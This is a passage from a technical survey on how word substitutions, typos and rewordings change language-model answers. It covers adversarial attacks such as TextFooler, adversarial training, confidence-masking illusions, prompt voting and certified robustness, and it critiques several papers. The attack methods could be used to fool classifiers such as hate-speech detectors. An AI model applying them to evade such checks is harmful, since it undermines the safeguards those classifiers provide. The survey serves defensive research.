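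Splitting a text into different tokens rarely does great damage to a capable model. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance over 20 benchmarks when every text was split at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. These figures are favourable, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports large differences between models, tasks and the 27 languages it covers. Still, a synonym usually changes only a few tokens, so the new split is more likely to change an answer the model was unsure of than one it was confident in.

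*TokSuite* (2025) finds that tokenisers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to spelling mistakes, because they keep "doctor" whole but break "doctro" into unfamiliar pieces.

### Maps of the important words

Researchers who edited prompts with TextFooler and BERT-Attack suggested that the edits draw a model's attention away from the text it should judge. Their coloured maps show the weight on each word before and after an edit. In one case, changing "Determine" to "Qetermine" moved the weight from "awful", which decided the review's label, to the misspelled word.

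One kind of map shows how strongly the error would respond to a small change in each word's representation, and the other shows how much the error changes when the word is deleted. Neither shows the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token contributes to the processing of another. Both kinds discard the sign, so a word that supports the right answer looks the same as one that works against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation has to get right both a word's importance and the direction of its effect.

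Maps of real attention weights also have problems. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) shows that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction, and that randomly shuffling the weights often barely changes the output. The weights were more informative in simple networks that average their inputs. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites work in which attention gave robust explanations in some cases. A map can suggest which word to examine, but the tester then has to change that word and check the model's output.

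### Treating the model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for a general explanation that doesn't depend on particular words. They start from a standard approximation. Near a point $a$, a smooth function is almost a straight line:

$$f(x) \approx f(a) + f'(a)\,(x - a)$$

If the slope $f'(a)$ is 3 and $x$ is 0.1 away from $a$, the output changes by about 0.3.

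A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. Let $\Delta h_i$ be the difference between two prompts in the $i$-th number, and let $g_i$ be the slope of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that number. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of the right answer after each prompt, then

$$\log p_1 - \log p_0 \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta h_i$$

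The sum can't be larger than the length of the list of slopes times the distance between the two hidden states:

$$\Big|\sum_i g_i\,\Delta h_i\Big| \le \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the log-probability of the right answer has slopes of 0.3 and 0.4 with respect to them. These slopes form a vector of length 0.5. If two hidden states differ by 3 and 4, the distance between them is 5 and the log-probability changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the largest change possible at that distance. This multiplies or divides the probability of the right answer by about 12. If the states differ by 4 and −3, the distance is still 5, but the log-probability changes by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

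Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to about four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slopes became smaller, but not enough to keep the limit low. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they move prompts with the same meaning apart.

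The algebra doesn't establish this. A high limit allows a large change but doesn't cause one, as the second example shows. The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small differences, and a difference of 70 may be far too large. The comparison with images is also doubtful, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, and two such vectors can never be more than 2 apart. The distances in the language model must come from unscaled vectors, so they may have grown partly because the vectors became longer.

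In a more direct test, Liu and Chu copied the hidden state from one prompt into the model's calculation for the other. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without copying. It fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three-quarters. They take this as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity. But copying makes the remaining calculations more alike, so the difference should shrink under almost any explanation.

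Their comparison of edits is more practical. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then word replacements with equivalents. They also compared synonym swaps with edits that shift or reorder the tokens, but their main text and appendix are inconsistent about which moved the state more.

Looking inside a model may not reveal a single cause. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced five wordings of a counting instruction through Llama 3.2 3B. The model answered 14 with the original wording, 8 with two others, and 10, the correct answer, with the remaining two. Yet just before a late layer, its internal state already pointed to 10 for both the original wording and one of the wordings that produced the correct answer.

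### Wordings that go with stable answers

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for words that are common in stable prompts. They took 12,000 instructions and had a language model write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. The variants included paraphrases, changes of style, irrelevant background, vaguer wording and typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all the prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

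Instructions with high average scores also had more consistent scores. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the 11 versions, the fitted line is

$$\text{average score} = 93.60 - 1.083\,s$$

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it may be arithmetic. A few bad answers among good ones lower the average and widen the spread, while an average near 100 leaves little room for variation. For example, if ten versions score 90 and one scores 20, the average falls from 90 to 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 20.

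Xie and colleagues found that the 3,247 instructions with above-median scores and below-median variation used more specialist terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". These words may reflect the kind of task as much as how it was worded, since a request that mentions an algorithm is probably about programming.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the words themselves help by having software add such terms and directions to other prompts. Variation fell in all six kinds of task. On coding, the standard deviation dropped from 12.96 to 7.73 and the average score rose from 77.17 to 83.22. But the average score fell from 78.85 to 72.55 in creative writing and from 83.49 to 81.47 on health questions.

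Some of the gain in consistency comes from narrowing the request. In one example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list becomes a request for one that uses QuickSort. Fewer programs satisfy the new request, so the answers vary less. Naming the method is good advice for someone who wants QuickSort, but it doesn't explain why two equivalent requests get different answers.

### Which explanations predict new failures

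An explanation is most useful if it can identify a harmful edit before anyone tries it. The training-data explanation does this best. Murray and colleagues saw that LaTeX appeared with an unavailable tool in the training data, so they added LaTeX to other problems and found the errors they expected. Developers of closed models could do the same with their own data, but outsiders can only guess at the cues.

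The structure account can also be used to make predictions, but it has worked most clearly in models that Shaib and colleagues trained to have the weakness. Predictions based on tokens are more reliable for misspellings than for fluent synonyms. Liu and Chu's limit can help to compare models, since those with lower limits tended to be less sensitive than others in the same family. It is of little use for predicting which edit will change an answer, because it doesn't account for whether the differences add up or cancel out.

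The attention maps mostly describe an edit's effect after the fact. Adding "and true is true" to a prompt sometimes corrected a model's answer, and the map then showed more weight on the right label. If an irrelevant addition can either distract a model or help it focus, researchers can't use the map to explain the effect until they have seen the model's answer.

### Telling the causes apart

The invented review from earlier shows how to narrow down the cause. Changing "cast" to "troupe" and "delightful" to "pleasing" produced "The jokes are old but the troupe is pleasing" and lowered the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.90 to 0.44.

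1. **Revert the edits one at a time.** Putting "cast" back raises the confidence to 0.62 and restores the right label. But "pleasing" had already lowered it from 0.90 to 0.62, a larger drop than the one "troupe" caused. The edit that tips the answer isn't always the one that did most of the damage, so the tester should also try each edit alone.
2. **Swap in frequent synonyms.** If "actors" works where "troupe" fails, rarity is a suspect. With an open model, the tester can then keep "cast" and change only how it splits into tokens. If that also flips the answer, the split alone is enough to cause the error.
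3. **Keep the structure and change the words.** "The seats are hard but the view is lovely" has the same pattern and should also be positive. If the classifier labels many such sentences negative, it may be reacting to the pattern.
4. **Keep the words and change the structure.** "The troupe is pleasing but the jokes are old" changes the emphasis, so "The troupe is pleasing, though the jokes are old" is a safer test. If the right label returns, the order or structure contributed to the error.
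5. **Make harmless edits of the same size elsewhere.** If many of these also flip the answer, the model was probably undecided, and the original edit needs no special explanation.

One sentence can only suggest a cause. The tester should write down which new edits should make the model fail if that cause is right and which should be harmless, then try both kinds on fresh texts. A second model with different training is a useful control, as Qwen2 was for Tülu 3. If both models fail, the tester should check again that the edited texts are valid.

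## Training models and writing prompts that withstand edits

Once a tester knows why an edit changes a model's answer, a developer can sometimes remove the cause. Murray and colleagues did this by changing the mix of true and false premises in Tülu 3's training data. Often nobody knows the cause, or there are too many causes to fix one by one. The developer can then train the model on edited texts and hope it learns to ignore such edits in general. People who can't retrain a model can choose its prompt more carefully, or ask the same question in several wordings and combine the answers.

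### Training on the worst edit

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted edit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', y; \theta) \Big]$$

Here $S(x)$ is again the set of edited versions of $x$ that the rules allow, and $y$ is the right answer. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.1 and two permitted rewordings have losses of 0.3 and 2.0. Ordinary training uses only the loss of 0.1, which leaves almost nothing to correct, while adversarial training reduces the loss of 2.0.

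Training a language model on the worst possible edit of each example would take far too much computation, because one attack can take hundreds of queries and the worst edit may change whenever the weights do. Developers therefore use approximations. The simplest is to attack a finished model once, add the texts that fooled it to the training data under their original labels, and train again.

A quicker method keeps the words but shifts their vectors slightly in the direction that raises the loss, as an image attack does with pixels. The gradient gives that direction, but the shifted vectors don't correspond to any word, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker could write.

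The third approach attacks the model again and again as training proceeds, so that the edits keep up with its current weaknesses. (Arockiaraj and colleagues' rounds of trigger search and retraining took this form.)

### Whether added texts help

The simplest approach is to add adversarial edits to the training data. The TextFooler paper reports that doing this with its own edits raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

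Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on short film reviews and found no significant gain. They attacked all 9,595 training reviews, producing 7,382 edited texts with TextFooler and 825 with the stricter TFAdjusted. They added each set to a copy of the training data and trained five models on each copy with different random seeds. Robustness varied so much between seeds that they suspect the earlier gain was a lucky result from training only one model.

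Later work suggests other reasons why a fixed set of edited texts helps so little. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced a faster attack, A2T, to make repeated attacks practical. A2T ranks the words with a single gradient calculation instead of deleting each in turn, and it uses a smaller sentence encoder. It attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

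They trained each model normally for one pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, they attacked the current model until they had edited texts equal to 20% of the training set. These are the attack success rates against BERT before and after this training, as percentages:

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, used in training | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
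| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

The training worked well against A2T itself, but outside IMDB it made little difference to most other attacks. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell by only one point even with repeated attacks, so it is unsurprising that Morris and colleagues found no benefit there with a fixed set. The table may understate the benefit, though, because the other attacks have looser rules than A2T. Some of their remaining successes are probably invalid texts for which the model was right to change its answer.

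Testing on old attack texts also exaggerates progress. The retrained BERT correctly labelled 94% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool the ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler attacked the retrained model directly, it found new edits and succeeded 66% of the time.

Invalid texts harm training as well as testing. In a second version of A2T, a masked language model chose the replacement words. Training on its edits lowered accuracy on unedited text in all eight tests, by up to three points. Yoo and Qi think many of these replacements changed the meaning, so the model being trained was learning wrong answers.

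More recent results are mixed too. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with or without 10% edited texts in the data. After all three tasks, including edited texts had lowered the A2T attack's success rate from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias but raised it from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech. They write that the protection was strongest on hate speech, which contradicts their table.

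Together, these results favour Morris and colleagues. Adding one fixed batch of edited texts to the training data does not reliably make a model withstand edits. Attacking the model repeatedly during training works better, but mainly against the kind of edit used in training.

### Models that only look robust

Most attacks work by watching the model's confidence fall, so a model can resist them simply by hiding that fall. A classifier gives each label a raw score, and the gap between the scores determines its confidence. With two labels and a gap of $g$,

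$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose an edit narrows the gap from 2 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and the attacker knows that the edit helped. At 0.1, it falls from 0.999999998 to 0.99995, which looks like no change at all if the attacker sees three decimal places. The answer is the same at either temperature, because the higher score stays higher.

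In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) lowered the temperature of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and tested it on short film reviews. Its accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the model had learned nothing new. Most of the apparent gain disappeared once they rescaled the model's confidences before attacking.

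The same thing can happen by accident. Some training methods scale every gradient to a standard size, and Raina and colleagues found that this scaling made models extremely confident. One such method seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%. Methods without this side effect changed accuracy much less. Adding misspelled texts to the training data gave 22.4%, and two ways of shifting word vectors gave 19.9% and 19.5%. A third way, which allows only mixtures of synonyms' vectors, lowered accuracy to 15.1%. Anyone testing a defence should therefore rescale the model's confidence first.

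### Seven defences and a variant under the same attacks

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared seven published defences and a new one on six datasets. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT shift word vectors during training. The others discourage overconfidence. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling too low. Label smoothing trains the model towards, for example, 90% confidence in the right label instead of 100%, and Wang and Lin also tested an adversarial version of it. TTSO divides the model's raw scores by a temperature of 10 during training, and the new method, TTSO++, varies that temperature slightly.

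The table shows results for RoBERTa as percentages. SST has sentences from film reviews, MRPC has sentence pairs to classify by whether they mean the same thing, and SIQA has multiple-choice questions about social situations.

| Defence | SST, no attack | SST, TextFooler | MRPC, TextFooler | SIQA, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 58.0 |
| PGD | 94.3 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 58.4 |
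| FreeLB | 95.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 59.0 |
| TAVAT | 95.2 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 62.3 |
| Flooding-X | 95.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 58.0 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5 | 23.5 | 10.6 | 59.8 |
| TTSO | 94.7 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 59.2 |
| TTSO++ | 94.8 | 48.9 | 50.4 | 63.0 |

Shifting word vectors achieved very little, as it did for DeBERTa. The large apparent gains in the last two rows need rescaling. A model trained at a temperature of 10 has to produce a raw gap of 20 to get the confidence that a gap of 2 would normally give. If the developer then uses the model at a temperature of 1, almost every confidence is close to 100% and the attack loses its signal.

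Wang and Lin ran the attacks at their default settings and don't mention rescaling in their description of the experiments. Much of the gain from 8% to 46% or 49% may therefore not be real. Some of it may be, since Raina and colleagues report that training at a high temperature improves genuine robustness.

The advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO is doubtful for another reason. TTSO++ adds half the entropy of the model's prediction to the temperature of 10. With two labels, the entropy can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Differences between training runs seem a more likely cause of a three-point gain than such a small adjustment.

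### Protection against one attack and exposure to another

A defender doesn't know which attack will come, so a defence should work against attacks the model wasn't trained on. Tamber and colleagues tested this on models that retrieve documents, rerank search results or score answers. They penalised a model whenever an edited text got a higher score than the original, using a different kind of edit for each version of the model. They also trained one version by shifting word vectors and another to give paraphrases similar scores.

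The word attacks could make so many edits that most eventually succeeded, so the number of search steps is more informative than the success rate. The table shows the average number of steps for attacks on the reranker, with failed attacks counted as 512. The last column shows the share of relevant passages whose score rose when an attacker inserted an unrelated sentence.

| Training | Misspellings | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
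|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Misspellings | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Shifted word vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted sentences | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Combination of all but paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training on misspellings also made word swaps harder, but it gave no protection against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that weakness but left the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps. In the model that scores answers, however, the same training made masked-language-model swaps harder, raising their average from 49 steps to 74.

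The combination gave the broadest protection, and the reranker's ordinary search results improved slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4 on a standard measure. But masked-language-model swaps still succeeded 92% of the time. This attack doesn't limit how much the swaps can change the meaning, so after dozens of them some irrelevant passages may really have become relevant.

Paraphrase training looks useless in this table, but none of the attacks was a paraphrase. Its value against fluent rewording remains untested here.

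### Choosing a prompt

Worked examples in the prompt are the easiest thing to try for someone who can't retrain the model. They reduced the damage from edited instructions in PromptRobust, but did little for several models when the edit was an irrelevant clause in a math problem.

The choice of prompt also matters, and people usually pick the one with the best score. Suppose prompt A scores 92% as written and 88%, 85% and 71% in three rewordings, while prompt B scores 89%, 88%, 87% and 86%. Choosing by the best score gives A. Choosing by the worst gives B, which loses three points at best and gains fifteen at worst. If $R(p)$ is the set of rewordings of prompt $p$, the rule is

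$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \min_{r \in R(p)} \text{accuracy}(r)$$

This rule makes sense when colleagues or customers will write their own versions of the prompt. A company that will keep its prompt fixed should instead compare candidate prompts on reworded inputs.

The lowest of several scores partly reflects bad luck. If ten equally good wordings have a true accuracy of 88% and each is tested on 200 questions, with independent errors, the lowest score will typically be three or four points below their average. The winning prompt therefore needs a second test on new questions.

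Software can also search for a robust prompt. Sadrieh describes BATprompt, which edits the inputs, uses a language model to find ways to improve the prompt, and revises the prompt to withstand the edits. BATprompt doesn't need access to the target model's weights, but it has to repeat the search for each new task.

No choice of prompt can remove the problem entirely, because the best wording varies from question to question, as Sadrieh found.

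### Voting over several wordings

Instead of relying on one wording, a system can ask each question in several ways and take the most common answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question has five wordings, and the model answers each correctly with probability 0.8. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three answers are right is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942$$

Voting would raise accuracy from 80% to 94% if errors in different wordings were independent. But a model that doesn't know a fact will probably get the question wrong in every wording. Suppose this happens on 15% of the questions. To average 80% overall, the model must get about 94% right on the rest, and voting lifts that to 99.8%. Total accuracy is then $0.85 \times 0.998$, or about 85%, and extra wordings can't raise it further. If all the errors are of this kind, voting doesn't raise accuracy at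 all.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model gets a question right in 40% of wordings, a majority vote across five wordings is right 32% of the time.

If every rewording of an edited text keeps the word that misled the model, the model's answers may all be wrong. Rewordings that replace the word can restore the right answer, but they can also change the question, so they need the same checks as any other edit.

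Sadrieh describes Ask Me Anything, a system that turns each input into several questions and combines the answers based on their estimated reliability. The combined answers beat a single hand-tuned prompt. Self-consistency, a related method, samples several chains of reasoning from one fixed prompt. It reduces random variation between runs but can't correct errors that the prompt's wording causes.

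### Training for stable answers across prompts

A developer can instead train the model on many wordings of each instruction, so that users need only one. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on two Llama models and two Qwen models. The training data covered 48 datasets, and the tests used 11 others with unfamiliar tasks and prompts. Each dataset had several human-written prompts.

Training on different wordings of the same example often pushes the model's weights in different directions. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least one wording would raise the weight and at least one other would lower it. Averaging the gradients across wordings made the update about a fifth smaller.

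Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, deals with this in three steps. It discards the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient values, finds whether the positive or negative values for each weight have the larger total magnitude, and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 for one weight, the ordinary average is 0.13, but Prompt-TIES drops the −0.4 and averages the other two to get 0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random in the first step.

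To measure stability, Sadrieh took the questions that a model could answer in at least one wording and calculated the variance of its scores across wordings. Both methods roughly halved this variance on the two small models but had no such advantage on the two models with 8 billion parameters, which were trained with LoRA. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and Sadrieh suspects that its updates don't combine well in this way.

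A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Another version of Llama 3.2 1B had been especially inconsistent on six questions. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

Simply shuffling all the wordings into the training data improved average performance more. It raised the average score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on one wording, but it did not reliably reduce the variance. The comparison favours the shuffled data because those models trained for several times as many steps, although Sadrieh reports that longer training hadn't helped in early tests.

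More elaborate methods were less dependable. One penalises a model for giving different answers to different wordings. It had the best results on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Model size alone is not a dependable defence against edits. In Sadrieh's tests, small models' scores varied several times as much between wordings as large models' scores did. But the small models were trained in full and the large ones with LoRA, so size was not the only difference between them. As model size increased, the gap between the best and worst prompts narrowed from 28.7 to 21.7 points in the Llama family but widened in the Qwen family.

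Turbal and colleagues found that larger models weren't consistently more resistant to word substitution either. Averaged over their three tasks and two attacks, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time against BERT, 49% against its larger version, and 41% against both sizes of RoBERTa. The rate was 44% for the smallest GPT-2 and 49% for the largest. It was 56% for Gemma 2B, which is larger than any of these. The biggest models again used LoRA, and none had more than 2.7 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about frontier models.

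They also found that extra training on a related task could make a model both more accurate and more vulnerable to attack. GPT-2's accuracy at detecting gender bias rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, while the attack success rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%.

There is less evidence that longer reasoning helps models withstand edits. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' mathematics tests, irrelevant clauses lowered o1-preview's accuracy less than GPT-4o's, but these are different models, so longer reasoning may not explain the gap. A fair test would give one model the same edited questions with short and long limits on its reasoning, and repeat each condition several times to allow for chance.

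### What each remedy costs

Changes to training require extra computation only once and don't slow the finished model, while voting needs no training but multiplies the computation for every answer. If the system sends all five wordings at the same time, the user waits for the rewording step and then for the slowest of the five replies. Sending two wordings first, and the other three only if the answers differ, saves money but misses errors that the first two answers share.

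In the table, the accuracy figures for shifted word vectors, label smoothing and high-temperature training are for RoBERTa in Wang and Lin's benchmark.

| Remedy | Ordinary accuracy | Extra computing | Extra delay per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding edited texts once | little change | about 17 seconds per IMDB review with TextFooler | none |
| Repeated attacks with A2T | from 0.4 points lower to 0.5 higher; up to 3 lower with a masked language model | about 6 seconds per IMDB review, repeated before each pass | none |
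| Shifting word vectors | at most 0.8 points lower | 2 to 10 times the training time | none |
| Label smoothing or high-temperature training | at most 1.5 points lower | up to 1.2 times the training time | none |
| Shuffling in many wordings | average score 1.4 to 4.1 points higher | about five times the training steps | none |
| Prompt-TIES | some loss on Llama 3.2 1B | memory for a separate gradient for each wording | none |
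| Worked examples | depends on the task | a longer input for every query | slight |
| Choosing a prompt by its worst score | may give up the highest score | 20,000 queries to try ten prompts in ten wordings on 200 questions | none |
| Automatic prompt search | depends on the task | a new search for each task | none, unless the prompt gets longer |
| Voting over five wordings | higher if errors differ, little change if they are shared | five answers instead of one, plus the rewording | the rewording and the slowest reply |

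## Proving that no permitted edit can change the answer

A model trained to withstand edits can still fail on an edit that nobody has tried. A review with ten replaceable words and five alternatives for each has $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million, including the original. Running a model on all of them would take a week at a hundredth of a second each. For real IMDB reviews, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of $10^{31}$ versions per review. An attack that tries a few thousand versions and finds no error has left almost all of them untested.

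A *certificate* is a proof that no edit from a stated set can change the model's answer on a given input. It covers every version at once without running the model on each. *Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model gets right and for which such a proof exists. If the attack and the proof allow the same edits, then

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true worst-case accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

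A better attack can lower the figure on the right, and a better proof can raise the one on the left.

### Drawing a box around each word

Interval bound propagation came to text from image classification in 2019. Jia and colleagues start with the vectors of a word and its permitted replacements, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits define a box that contains all the vectors. The method then works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value that each number could take. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $a_j$ and adds $b$, and each input lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, its lowest possible output is

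$$b + \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j \ell_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j$$

If the right label still wins at the end under the worst combination of limits, the input has a certificate.

A hypothetical model adds up one score per word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. In a three-word review, the scores can range from 0.3 to 1.2, from 0.1 to 0.5, and from −0.5 to −0.1, depending on which replacements are used. The lowest possible total is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is below zero, so this does not prove that the answer stays "positive" under every permitted edit.

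This doesn't prove an error either, because −0.5 may not be the score of any real word. Suppose the third word and its only replacement have the vectors (−0.3, 0) and (−0.1, −0.2), and the model adds the two coordinates. Both words score −0.3. The box around them also contains the corner (−0.3, −0.2), which scores −0.5 but isn't the vector of either word. If we add each word's coordinates before taking the range, the lower limit rises to −0.3. The lowest total is then 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.3 = +0.1, which is a certificate.

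Jia and colleagues use a similar method, but their networks pass each word through a trained layer before drawing the box, so that the box fits the words more closely. Without this step, they couldn't get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a simplex, a shape with flat sides and as few corners as possible, and covers swapped characters as well as synonyms.

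Later layers add more slack, because the method forgets how numbers depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. An ordinary network therefore gets almost no certificates, even on inputs where it happens to be robust. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the worst-case loss, widening the boxes gradually. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB, as percentages:

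| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Four randomly edited copies of each review added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Minimising the worst-case limit | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The last network's true worst-case accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the network trained on edited copies, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. However, the last network's ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and its training took two to four times as long. On SNLI, a still simpler network reached a certified accuracy of 72.7%, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 83% to 79%.

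Certificates are also quick to compute once the network is trained. Computing them for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. A system could check every incoming text and send the uncertified ones to a person. If every word is listed as a synonym of its own synonyms, a successful adversarial text can never get a certificate, because the proof would have to cover the original text, for which the network gives a different answer.

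### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how fast a network's output can change. Let $M_{ij}$ be the steepest possible slope of output $i$ with respect to input number $j$. If an edit moves each input number by $\delta_j$, the output changes by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

For example, if an edit moves two numbers by 0.2 and 0.3 and their respective steepest slopes are 1 and 2, the output changes by at most 0.8. Training adds a penalty for large slopes. Bouri and Saoud worked out the slopes for convolutional networks, for BiLSTMs (which read a text in both directions) and for S4, a network that carries a running summary of the text. One training pass for a BiLSTM took 25 seconds with this method, compared with almost five minutes with interval bound propagation.

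In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit $T_{ijk}$ on how fast the slopes themselves can change:

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

For the same network, the formula can't give a tighter limit, although they call the result tighter. $M_{ij}$ already holds for every possible input, so the first sum is a valid limit alone, and the second sum is never negative. Penalising curvature during training may still produce a better network.

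The two papers report "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB (2025) and 90.7% on Yahoo questions (2026), but their results tables show that these are accuracies under a particle-swarm attack, not certified accuracies.

The 2026 figures also count only texts that the network got right before the attack, while the 2025 figures seem to count all texts. Multiplying the newer figures by ordinary accuracy puts them on the same footing. These are the percentages for convolutional networks under three attacks:

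| Method | Texts | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, as reported | Under attack, all texts | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IMDB | 90.2 | 76.3 to 84.3 | 76.3 to 84.3 | none given |
| 2026 | IMDB | 79.4 | 80.3 to 92.3 | about 64 to 73 | none given |
| 2025 | Yahoo | 72.8 | 66.1 to 67.3 | 66.1 to 67.3 | none given |
| 2026 | Yahoo | 63.3 | 88.6 to 90.7 | about 56 to 57 | none given |

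Calculated this way, the reported gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo becomes a loss of about ten points, and the newer method does worse in all twelve comparisons, including those for BiLSTMs.

Bouri and Saoud also report that a system using BERT was 90.6% accurate on IMDB under attack by TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. But they kept BERT fixed and fed its vectors into a smaller network, and their slopes describe only that smaller network. A synonym can change BERT's vectors for the whole sentence, and the method doesn't limit how much. The BiLSTM calculation has a similar gap, because it covers only the last step in each direction.

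### Transformers

BERT and today's language models are transformers, which are much harder to certify than the networks above. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and the slack in the bounds accumulates over many layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bound propagation on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

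One remedy is to replace the boxes with sloping planes, which keep track of how each number depends on the input. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $xy$ can't exceed $x$, and it can't exceed $y$ either. At $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.1$, the true product is 0.09. The first plane gives a limit of 0.9 and the second a limit of 0.1, but elsewhere the first is better. Earlier work always used the same one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend the two:

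$$xy \le (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,y, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Any $\alpha$ in that range gives a valid limit, so a program can adjust thousands of them by gradient descent until the proof succeeds.

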